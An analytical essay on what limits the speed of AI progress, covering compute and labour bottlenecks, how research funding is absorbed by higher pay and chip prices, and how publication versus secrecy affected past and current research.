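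It also treats algorithmic progress as a single quantity, although agents probably help more with some parts than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results take few resources to check, such as making models run faster. Some of these gains are limited. For example, a program that already runs at half its maximum speed can only become twice as fast. Agents could therefore produce a burst of progress that ends when the remaining gains have to come from methods that take many resources to test.

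*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* considers another possible shortage, that of the compute that runs the agents. It distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. If agents learn to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the lab has to spread the same chips over more work. Human labour limits progress if agents become more efficient but can't learn the remaining tasks.

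Sustained acceleration requires a return above 1 for both capability and efficiency. The paper's main estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%. According to the paper, 49% is not the probability of an acceleration, because it depends on the ranges chosen for uncertain inputs. The finding about efficiency is firmer, and it suggests that labs are more likely to run short of chips for agents than of tasks that agents can do.

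That finding assumes that a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a person, and that an AI system can do every task up to a certain length. These assumptions may fit programming better than research judgement. A good researcher may need only ten minutes to see that a project isn't worth starting, but an agent that can complete a week of coding might still get that decision wrong. The model also leaves out experiment compute, so it can't show whether a lab with plenty of capable agents would have enough chips left to test their ideas.

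## How funding turns into progress, and when it does not

A lab that runs short of chips for experiments or agents will usually try to buy more. An extra dollar adds to the world's research if it brings a new person into the field or pays for a chip that nobody would otherwise have made. It can instead raise the pay of the same researchers or the price of the same chips, or replace a dollar that another funder would have spent. Economists call this crowding out.

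### When spending grows faster than supply

Spending on researchers equals their number multiplied by their average pay. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, Romer (2001) uses this identity to explain why research budgets can grow without producing more research. If training takes years and few people can move in from other professions, the number of researchers hardly changes in the short run, so the extra money goes into higher pay.

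Suppose a country has 1,000 machine learning researchers, all at private labs that pay them $200,000 a year each. The government then starts a research programme that spends $40 million a year on salaries. If the number of researchers is fixed and the labs keep their salary budgets at $200 million, average pay rises to $240,000. The programme can accurately report that it created 167 research jobs, but the private labs can now afford only 833 researchers, so the country still has 1,000 after spending the $40 million.

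The result is less stark if higher pay attracts more researchers. If a 1% rise in pay increases the number of researchers by s%, where s is the elasticity of supply, then a 1% increase in spending raises their number by about s / (1 + s)%. The table shows what the extra $40 million achieves at different values of s.

| Elasticity of supply | Researchers | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $240,000 |
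| 0.5 | 1,063 | $226,000 |
| 1 | 1,095 | $219,000 |
| 4 | 1,157 | $207,000 |
| Unlimited | 1,200 | $200,000 |

Chip factories that already run at full capacity can't make more within a quarter, so extra spending raises prices, lengthens the queue or takes chips from other buyers. Over several years, high prices give suppliers a reason to build more factories.

A single grant is too small to change prices, but prices rise when many buyers increase their budgets together. Each funder may therefore find that its own money hires researchers at the going rate, even if all the funders together have added very few researchers to the field.

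### What government spending did to pay

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American wage data from 1968 to 1994 to test whether federal research spending raises the pay of scientists and engineers. This spending rose by 11% as a share of national output during the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984. According to Romer, Goolsbee's estimates imply that the increase raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. A project that spent its whole budget on physicists could therefore hire only about 4.5% more of them with 11% more money.

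Goolsbee concluded that usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30% to 50% too high. He also argued that subsidies reduce research elsewhere. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) quotes his example of computer makers who get no federal money but have to pay their electrical engineers more because defence projects compete for the same people.

The pattern across professions supports his explanation. Forbes ASAP reports that pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose skills defence projects needed, but not for mining, civil, industrial or chemical engineers. A general boom would probably have helped both groups. But governments that fund more defence research often buy more aircraft too, and manufacturers need engineers to build them, so some of the rise in pay may have come from aircraft production rather than research.

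Higher pay can eventually attract more people, but Romer found that American students responded weakly. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of doctorates in natural science and engineering that American universities awarded each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 for citizens and doubled from 4,500 to 9,000 for foreigners. The number of first degrees in computer science showed no strong trend through the 1980s and 1990s, although personal computers and the internet were creating demand for graduates. Romer blames universities, which seldom told applicants what graduates earned and had little reason to shift resources from other departments to science teaching. If he is right, immigration rules strongly affect how much research a bigger budget can buy.

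The speed of a funding increase also matters. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* examines the 1998–2003 doubling of the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. It finds that the rapid growth and the slowdown that followed caused serious problems in the market for researchers and did little to make scientific careers more attractive to young people.

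Slower budget growth can reduce the money for new grants even if the budget is never cut. Suppose an agency awards four-year grants and its budget grows by 15% a year, which doubles it in five years. New grants take up about 30% of the budget each year. If the budget then stops growing, the agency still has to pay for grants from the previous three years, which leaves 20% for new ones. The money for new grants falls by a third in one year, just as the people trained during the boom start to apply.

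The evidence on longer periods is more favourable. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) identified all the significant changes in research funding at five American agencies since the Second World War. Increases in non-defence funding led to more innovation and, in the long run, to higher business productivity, meaning output that extra workers and equipment can't explain. They estimate a return of 140% to 210% and attribute a fifth of business productivity growth since the war to government-funded research.

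Public money can also draw in private money. ITIF (2019), a technology policy institute, summarises a study by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen of the rise in defence research across rich countries after 2001. They found that a 10% increase in public spending on defence research raised private research spending by 4.3%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Goolsbee, because a company that has to pay its engineers more also spends more on research. But it is evidence against the idea that public money simply replaces private money.

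### What grants change

A funder can estimate what its grants achieve by comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. NIH, for example, scores applications and mostly funds them in order of score until the money runs out. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so any later difference between them is probably due to the grant. Comparing all winners with all losers is less reliable because the winners probably had better projects.

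Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, used the funding cutoff to study applications for standard research grants between 1980 and 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They suggest the effect was small because rejected applicants found money elsewhere.

If losing applicants found money elsewhere, the study measures the effect of replacing one source of funding with another. For example, if a losing applicant raises $1.2 million from a charity, the comparison shows only what the winner's extra $0.5 million achieved. It also leaves out anyone the charity would otherwise have supported, whose research may have shrunk. The result is good evidence that a single grant changes its winner's output less than its size suggests. It does not show that abolishing all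 the grants would reduce the number of scientific papers by only 7%, because the losing applicants could not all have found money elsewhere.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) avoids part of this problem by studying whole areas of research. Each area is a disease combined with a scientific approach in a given year, such as cancer and cell signalling. Near the funding cutoff, some areas have more successful applications than expected by luck, and others have fewer. The paper calls this difference windfall funding and uses it to estimate how money affects patenting by private companies.

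An additional $10 million of NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every two or three grants. Half of the patents resulting from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for, so a study that followed only the intended disease would miss them.

To check whether public money had merely replaced companies' own research, Azoulay and colleagues counted all private patents in related areas, including those that cited no NIH research. If it had, the total would not have risen. In the working paper (2015, revised 2017), $10 million of NIH funding produced 2.0 patents that cited NIH-funded papers and 2.3 related patents overall, so there was no sign that companies had cut back. But the same $10 million led to only 0.05 to 0.08 patents on drugs that had been approved or had reached clinical trials, or one for every $125 million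 to $200 million.

Funders also use grants to move scientists to neglected topics. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that scientists applied for NIH grants on specified subjects mainly when the subject was already close to their own work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, while the amount of money offered mattered much less. An early draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that getting a scientist to make a fairly small change of direction took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract omits this figure but still describes the costs of switching as large. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive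 scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

Funding sometimes produces less progress than it could because of how it is divided among researchers. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham compared the resources that academic researchers have with the amounts that would produce the most science. They estimate that dividing the current budget better would achieve as much as raising it by roughly 40%. No funder could capture the whole gain, because it is hard to predict how much more or less each researcher should have.

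### Why machine learning may be different

The first difference is that machine learning spends a larger share of its budget on equipment. Equipment made up 5% to 7% of university research spending in the 1990s, according to Romer. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are around a third of the cost of training machine learning models, and that most of the rest goes on compute. An increase in pay therefore takes up a smaller share of the budget than it would in university research.

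Suppose a research budget grows by 20%, the number of researchers is fixed, and any amount of equipment can be bought at its current price. If labour and equipment combine in the Cobb–Douglas form, research effort rises by only about 1% when equipment is 6% of spending, as in biomedicine, but by 12% when compute is 60%, as in machine learning. Machine learning's advantage shrinks when chips are also scarce, as they were in late 2026.

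Romer also points out that if a government wants researchers to have more equipment, paying for it directly costs less than a general subsidy, because none of the money goes into salaries. This is a reason to give universities computing time instead of larger general grants, as long as they have people who can use it.

Changing direction is probably cheaper in machine learning than in biology. A biologist who moves to another disease may need new animals, instruments and collaborators, whereas a machine learning researcher can often use the same software and download a different model. Researchers moved to foundation models in large numbers between 2022 and 2024, and no agency had to pay each of them an extra $1 million a year. But foundation models were popular and offered good job prospects, so moving researchers to an unpopular subject could still be expensive.

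Finally, a biologist who fails to win a grant might apply to a charity and carry on with the same project, while a machine learning professor might accept free computing time from a company or take a job there. The professor could then produce more research but publish less of it, so counting papers would overstate the harm to progress of not getting the grant. Counting patents would miss many of the field's useful results, which researchers often release as free code.

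### Britain in 1973 and Canada in 2004

A famous cut in AI funding followed a survey of the field that Britain's Science Research Council commissioned from the mathematician James Lighthill and published in 1973. Lighthill judged that AI had achieved far less than its leaders had promised. He stressed that methods that solved small puzzles failed on realistic problems because the number of possibilities grew too fast. A program that considers ten options at each step has 100,000 sequences to search over five steps, but 10^20 over 20 steps.

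The Council then withdrew support from most AI research in British universities, and only a few groups, including those at Edinburgh and Sussex, carried on at any scale. British AI did little better until 1983, when the government launched Alvey, a £350 million computing programme it funded jointly with industry.

The cuts certainly reduced AI research in Britain, but it is much harder to say how much they slowed the field. The Council cut funding because progress had been disappointing, so progress might have stayed slow even with the money. The United States is a poor comparison because its military research agency also reduced support for AI at about the same time. More money in 1975 could have kept more researchers in the field and trained their successors, but it couldn't have bought computers nearly powerful enough for the methods that later succeeded.

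In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research started a programme on neural networks, the kind of model behind nearly all current AI. Most researchers then considered neural networks a dead end. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto led the programme, and its members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The programme was small and paid mainly for meetings, visits and some research time. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students built AlexNet, whose victory in an image-recognition contest persuaded much of the field to adopt neural networks.

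A little money could fund an unusual amount of research because the researchers already wanted to do this work, few companies were competing for them, and chips were cheap. Hinton's students trained AlexNet in under a week on two gaming chips that cost about $500 each. Today, a grant of the same size would pay for a few weeks of one top researcher's time.

But the programme's part in the breakthrough is uncertain. AlexNet didn't use the best-known early result from Hinton's group, a 2006 method for training a deep network one layer at a time. It needed gaming chips and a collection of over a million labelled images, which the programme had not paid for. A Swiss group outside the programme had won image-recognition contests with similar networks in 2011, so someone else might well have made the case for neural networks soon afterwards. People also remember this programme because it succeeded,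 and a fair estimate of what such funding achieves would have to include the small programmes for unfashionable ideas that led nowhere.

### Private capital in 2026

Private companies now spend far more on AI than governments do. At the start of 2026, Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. The combined total was roughly 70% more than they spent in 2025. Companies often revise such plans, and these figures include warehouses and offices as well as data centres.

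Most of this money doesn't pay for AI research. The data centres also run shopping sites, advertising systems and other companies' software. AI labs rent capacity in some of them, so adding Anthropic's compute spending to Amazon's capital spending may count the same chips twice.

The labs raise money from investors as well. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion, and OpenAI announced $110 billion, of which Amazon promised $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. Such totals can be misleading, because part of Amazon's money depended on conditions that OpenAI had yet to meet. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing capacity and chips, so some of what they invest will return to them as sales.

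Cunningham and colleagues report that lab revenue has roughly tripled each year, with exceptions such as Anthropic. Companies often quote annualized revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a lab's monthly revenue climbs steadily from $2 billion in January to $5 billion in December, it can announce annualized revenue of $60 billion, although it received only $42 billion that year. Stock market filings are more reliable than company announcements, which are more reliable than press reports based on unnamed sources.

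### Whether labs lack money or things to buy

In late 2026 the leading labs' spending on compute was growing faster than the supply of chips, so investors were evidently willing to pay for more compute than the industry could produce. An extra $10 billion would still have helped a single lab, but if every lab had received that much, the money would mostly have raised prices, at least for a year or two.

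Developers with enough money also can't always get permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion had been cancelled over the previous three years.

Money still limits frontier labs. They can spend this much only because investors keep providing it, and a lab that relied on its own revenue would have to buy fewer chips. Suppliers also expand faster when customers commit to buying years in advance, and only a lab with secure funding can make that commitment. Over the next few months, supply is a tighter limit than money, but money could become the tighter one over several years. It may already be the tighter limit for poorer developers, as Brookings suggests it is for Chinese start-ups.

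Universities are short of chips mainly because they lack money, or lack money that they are allowed to spend on chips. A typical academic AI researcher can use four chips, which cost about $70,000 a year to rent at $2 an hour each. Renting four more for each of 10,000 research groups would cost $700 million a year, or 1.4% of what OpenAI had committed to compute for 2026. This would hardly affect the price of chips, so nearly all the money would turn into computing time.

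Hiring is harder to fix in this way. If a thousand universities each tried to hire two more machine learning engineers, they would compete with one another and with companies for the same people. Much of the money would go into higher pay, as in Romer's example, unless the universities trained people who would not otherwise have entered the field.

### The loop from better models to more compute

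Better models attract customers and investors, whose money buys compute for larger training runs and more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI is not yet causing a self-sustaining acceleration, but they leave out this funding loop, partly because they expect it to be slower.

A rough calculation shows how much the loop could matter. Revenue has tripled each year, while the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year. Each point has therefore come with about 8% more revenue. The index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold. If budgets grow in line with revenue, 1% more training compute brings in about 0.5% more money for compute. If compute is 60% of research effort and the return to research is 1, the extra experiments add about 0.3%.

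Research agents add about 0.56 on the same scale, based on the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which brings the total to about 1.4. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even without growth in human staff, so including revenue reverses the conclusion. The table shows what happens if the productivity gain is only twofold, or if better models account for only half of the growth in revenue.

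| Productivity gain from agents | All revenue growth comes from better models | Half of it does |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Twofold | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The lower figures are more plausible. Revenue would have grown somewhat even if models had stopped improving, because many companies were only beginning to use them. Some of that revenue also goes to serving the new customers, and a data centre takes a year or more to build, so any acceleration from this source would be slower than one from better algorithms alone.

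Competition for chips weakens the loop further for the field as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues note that a single growing company can buy more chips without much effect on prices. If every lab's revenue rises at once and half of the extra spending goes into higher chip prices, the contribution from revenue halves, as in the last column of the table. A single lab could therefore be in a self-sustaining loop, taking chips from other labs, even if the field as a whole is not.

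AI's effect on the wider economy has so far added little to the funding of AI progress. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Another study that Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the benefit people get from chatbots is substantially greater than the revenue of the companies that make them. Labs that found a way to charge for more of that benefit could buy more compute without improving their models.

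For now, labs' budgets depend more on what investors expect than on what customers pay. This lets labs expand faster than revenue alone would allow, since investors pay today for chips that may earn money in three years. But research budgets can also fall suddenly. A lab that gets $20 billion a year from customers and $20 billion from investors would lose half its budget if the investors stopped funding it, even if its models were still improving and its revenue had not fallen.

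## How publication and secrecy affect the pace

A lab can improve its models without paying for the research if another group has already done it and released the result. How much the lab saves depends on what the group released.

### What a group can release

| What the group releases | Work it saves others | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that something works | Attempts at goals that turn out to be out of reach | Finding a method, building it and training a model |
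| The method | Most of the search among possible designs | Writing code, tuning settings, collecting data and training |
| The code | Programming, and many small choices that papers leave out | Collecting data and training |
| The data | Collecting, cleaning and testing examples | Writing code and training |
| The trained model | The final training run and the research behind it | Adapting the model, or repeating the research to build a better one |

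Groups often release only part of their work. In 2021 DeepMind published a full description of AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, along with the trained model and the code to run it, but not the code to train it. Biologists could predict structures immediately, but anyone who wanted to retrain the model on other data had to write the training code first. OpenFold, a project led from Columbia University, released its own version of that code in 2022.

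The open OLMo 3 models give a rough limit on how much compute a developer can save by knowing how a model was made. The final training runs took 17.8% of the project's chip-hours, so a developer who had every method, setting and dataset, and made no mistakes, could reproduce the models with less than a fifth of the compute. To save the rest, the developer would have to download the finished models. Full knowledge would have saved more than 96% of the compute for the speech model Moshi, which was more experimental, so publication is most valuable to others when the research is most original.

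### The arguments for and against openness

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes how openness could speed up or slow down AI research. If a lab publishes what it already knows, more people can use it at little extra cost. Publication also lets researchers at different organisations avoid repeating each other's work. But economists since Joseph Schumpeter have argued that companies invest in research because they expect a temporary monopoly on the results. A rule that made them share every idea immediately could therefore lead them to fund less research.

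Suppose a field has 100 promising ideas and five labs that can each test 20 of them a year. If the labs choose at random and keep their results secret, they test about 67 different ideas between them, but each lab knows the results for only 20. If they announce their plans and publish their results, they test all 100 and every lab knows every result.

Suppose openness makes research less profitable, so each lab halves its budget. The labs test 50 ideas in total, fewer than the 67 they tested in secret, but each lab knows 50 results instead of 20. Openness would have to cut budgets by 80% before a lab knew as little as it did under secrecy.

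This overstates the benefit of openness because secrets leak, and publication adds less the faster they do. If each lab still learns half of what its rivals discover, it knows about 44 results under secrecy, and a 56% budget cut is enough to cancel the gain from publishing.

Bostrom gives several reasons why companies would keep investing even if they had to share their ideas. Doing research gives a company the skill to use other people's discoveries. Copying takes time, so the inventor still has a head start. A company may also own an asset that becomes more valuable when everyone knows the idea. In machine learning that asset is often compute, since a better training method is worth more to a lab with more chips.

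The Transformer is evidence both for publishing research and for keeping it secret. Google published the design and then used it widely in its own products, but OpenAI also used it for the GPT models and then for ChatGPT, which competes with Google's search engine. Google might have published less if it had foreseen this, but the field would then have had to wait for someone else to find the design.

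Bostrom also argued that labs have to publish to attract the best researchers, who want future employers to see their work. Scott Stern's 2004 study of job offers to biologists gives this some support. It found that employers that let scientists publish paid about 25% less. At that rate, a secretive lab would have to pay a third more than an open one for the same person. The leading AI labs can easily afford that, and their staff grew two- to threefold a year while they were publishing less. Researchers' wish to publish therefore seems too weak to keep a rich lab publishing.

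Bostrom thinks that a single lab sharing more than is profitable would probably speed up progress, because its rivals could still profit from their own secrets. He thinks the effect of a rule requiring every lab to share more is unclear. He also cites a model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which free inventions can slow growth by displacing commercial research.

That risk is greater for a trained model than for a method, because a free model competes directly with the models that labs sell, whereas a published training method lowers costs for every lab. If a lab with $10 billion of revenue lost a fifth of its customers to a free model, it would have $2 billion less to spend, including on research. The free model would still help thousands of groups that could never have trained one.

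Bostrom expected a little more openness to have at most a modest effect on the speed of AI development. When he wrote, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, so there was less left to release. Leading labs now keep much more of their work secret, so a single release from one of them could have a larger effect.

### When scientists lost access to research

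The First World War abruptly cut many scientists off from research abroad. It split the main scientific nations into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. Journals from the other camp arrived late, and conferences stopped or admitted only one camp. According to VoxEU's *The importance of frontier knowledge for the generation of ideas*, Allied scientists then boycotted German and Austrian colleagues until 1926. Scientists from the Central countries made up nine of the 24 participants at the first Solvay Conference in physics, in 1911, but the organisers invited none in 1921 or 1924.

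*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) used this break to measure the value of access to other people's research. It found that the share of citations to recent work from the opposing camp fell by about 85%. Citations to that camp's pre-war work did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists were unaware of the new research rather than simply refusing to cite it.

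They then compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with those who had relied on research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended heavily on work from the Central countries, while American biologists had not. After 1914 the biochemists' output of papers in leading journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists cut off from the best research also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

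Losing access to the best research did the most harm. Output fell at least twice as much among scientists who had relied on the most cited 1% of papers as among those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. The most productive scientists also lost far more than their less productive colleagues. Secrecy could do similar harm in machine learning, where the methods that labs most want to hide are probably the ones that would help others most.

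The war could have reduced output in other ways, but Iaria and colleagues found similar results when they left out chemists, who did the most weapons research, and when they allowed for separate trends in each field and camp. A more serious limit is that comparing groups of scientists can't show how much world science lost, because scientists who kept their access may have benefited from having fewer competitors. Researchers outside the frontier labs are also less isolated than scientists were in 1914, because they can use the labs' models and see what is possible, even if they can't read how the labs built them.

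### Cheaper access to research mice

In American genetics, by contrast, some research tools became easier to access in the late 1990s. DuPont controlled patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two techniques for engineering laboratory mice. Scientists who wanted to use these mice had to buy a costly licence and report to the company every year, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). In 1998 and 1999 DuPont reached agreements with the National Institutes of Health, after which academics needed only a one-page form and a small fee.

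The papers describing the mice were already public, so the agreements changed access to the mice themselves. The closest equivalent in machine learning is a developer releasing a trained model after publishing its method.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracked citations to 2,171 papers that each introduced a new mouse, and compared the DuPont mice with mice made by other techniques. After the agreements, citations to the papers on the DuPont mice rose by 30% relative to the others. The increase grew from 22% in the first few years to 43% later. It was also larger for Cre-lox mice (47%), which had been much harder to obtain before the agreements, than for Onco mice (27%).

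Most of the new citations came from researchers who had not cited work on the mouse before. A high entry cost discourages scientists from trying odd ideas that will probably fail, while a lab that has already paid can keep doing similar experiments. Universities quickly adopted BERT after Google released it, which fits this pattern.

The 30% figure probably overstates the gain to science. Some researchers may have switched to the DuPont mice from other mice, which would shift citations from one group to the other without adding any research. Switching less easily explains the greater variety of topics.

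The published version of the study, by Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), also reports that scientists did not create fewer new mice after access became cheaper. This weakens the argument that openness destroys the incentive to invent, but only for academics, who had grants and career advancement as incentives. The finding doesn't show whether DuPont would have paid for the original research if it had expected to give away access.

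### Secret patents in the Second World War

In 1940 the United States gave its patent office the power to keep inventions secret. During the war the office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, for inventions from radar to synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. Secrecy could therefore last from a few months, for an application filed in 1945, to five years, for one filed in 1940.

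*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) compared secret patents from each year with ordinary patents from the same year and technical field. By this measure, later inventors were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret patent from 1945 than one from 1940. The effect appeared only among companies that did no government war research. Contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with other firms, which may explain the difference.

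Long secrecy mainly reduced citations from patents filed three or four years later, and the gap then faded. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-up inventions was missing, but that the original ideas were not forgotten. A three-year delay would be enormous in machine learning, although most secrets probably don't last that long.

The study is weaker evidence about incentives. The companies with the most secrecy orders moved their research to other fields, and some still hadn't returned by 1960. But a secrecy order also withheld the patent and often prevented the company from selling its invention. For example, hardly any of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in DuPont's product catalogues of 1944 and 1946. An AI lab that hides its training method can still sell the model, so secrecy protects its income.

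### How quickly rivals copied breakthroughs

In machine learning, several groups have tried to match a famous result soon after its announcement. They had very different amounts of information:

| Breakthrough | What rivals could learn at first | Comparable result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Detailed paper, but no model or training code | Gopher, finished December 2020 | 7 months |
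| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | Outline of the design | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 (less accurate) | About 7 months |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Detailed paper, but no code | Chai-1, September 2024 | 4 months |
| o1, September 2024 | General approach | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

The delays don't get shorter with more information. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they include only breakthroughs that others managed to copy. But the similar delays suggest that once a group has a rough idea of the method, much of the remaining delay comes from engineering, access to chips and the training run.

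Ben Cottier reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), which traced how other developers built models like GPT-3. He judged that limited access to compute held them back most, followed by a shortage of people with the right engineering skills. The GPT-3 paper explained the model's design, which was a much larger version of a familiar one. EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers, wrote its own code and assembled a public dataset, but its largest model had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

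Meta set out to match GPT-3 and released the result, OPT-175B, in May 2022. Training took about two months on 992 chips. Faulty hardware forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and the team also had to change settings when training became unstable. GPT-3's paper gave little help with problems like these. Meta published its engineers' logbook, which let other teams learn how to handle them.

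Announcement dates can make a lab look further behind its competitors than it is. DeepMind finished training Gopher seven months after the GPT-3 paper but did not publish it for another year, so an outside observer in 2021 would have thought the gap was much larger.

The small academic team that built RoseTTAFold knew that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 used a mechanism called attention and a component that handles rotations in space. Epoch AI notes that the team did not know the exact design or the training techniques, because DeepMind published them on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half the training compute. The missing details probably explain some of the gap in accuracy, but the smaller training run may also have contributed.

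### Knowing only that something works

News of a success can change what rivals do, even if it reveals nothing about the method. Suppose an approach would cost a lab $20 million to develop and earn $100 million if it worked. If the lab thinks the chance of success is 10%, it expects to earn $10 million and doesn't try. Then a rival announces that it has succeeded. If the lab now thinks its chance is 60%, it expects to earn $60 million and starts work.

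The response to o1 is the clearest recent example. OpenAI revealed that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model improved with more training or longer reasoning. It hid the training details and the full text of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later and released R1 in January 2025. Moonshot presented a similar model the same day.

Epoch AI also relays a rumour that Anthropic had a working version within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. Such short delays suggest that some labs were already working on the idea. If so, they did not get it from the announcement, though the announcement may have influenced how they allocated their computing power. OpenAI had probably finished o1 well before announcing it, so its real lead was longer than these dates imply.

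A published method saves other researchers much more work than an announcement. After OpenAI released o1, many outsiders guessed that the model searched through branching lines of reasoning or that OpenAI had graded each step of its answers. DeepSeek's paper described a simpler method, which rewarded the model mainly for correct final answers. It also reported that the company had tried both search and step-by-step grading without success. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used the method to teach a small model to solve number puzzles for about $30.

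That experiment was far easier than building R1, so the difference between four months and a few days doesn't measure the paper's value. But researchers with $30 could not have tested all the theories about o1, so the announcement alone was of little use to them, though a well-funded lab could act on it.

DeepSeek's account of its failures was valuable because it could keep other labs from repeating them. If ten labs would each have spent $2 million on a method that doesn't work, a paragraph reporting the failure saves them up to $20 million. Labs have little reason to publish their failures, because doing so helps rivals and doesn't advertise a product.

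### What frontier labs now withhold

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, design and main sources of text. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and design, along with the hardware, training compute, training method and dataset construction. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons.

Google DeepMind, which had been among the most open companies, also became more cautious about publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made it harder to get other papers approved. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores each developer out of 100 on how much it discloses. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers also changed the questions.

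Companies still publish safety tests, benchmark scores and some research, but rivals can learn more from these about what a model can do than about how to build it. Stock market filings show what Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai spend on compute but don't disclose their methods. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025 but withheld the training data and much of the method.

Companies also change their policies when competitors change theirs. Epoch AI reports that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1, and that Baidu cited DeepSeek as a reason. Alibaba has published many of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next generation of models closed at first and offer open versions eventually.

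Secrecy hinders universities more than other frontier labs, which have the resources to rediscover a method. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concludes that hidden innovations could considerably slow developers of small models in catching up, but that they would still catch up in the long run as long as the field kept sharing some progress. The paper also notes that some innovations work only with one company's models, hardware and software, so publishing them would help others less.

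### How much of a model's performance comes from private methods

If secret methods were the main reason for the leaders' success, publishing them would let many more groups reach the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this with 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

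log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + company effect + model effect

Log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores change more slowly. The period effect represents improvements that the whole field shared, the company effect represents one developer's lasting advantage, and the model effect is whatever remains. Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to that power converts it into a multiple of compute. The last period's effect is 0.69, so a model from late 2024 or early 2025 performed as well as an earlier one with 7.5 times as much compute.

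Mertens and colleagues found a range of company effects. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 60 times. But compute mattered far more at the frontier. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models in the first and last periods, the score rose by 2.5 in log-odds:

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
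| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Company effects | +0.3 |
| Model effects | −1.3 |

The figure for compute's contribution depends on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10^27 calculations. Epoch AI's assumptions about the number of chips and the length of the run imply only about 1 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26, if the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed. With a tenth of the assumed compute and the same slope, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, which is still most of the gain.

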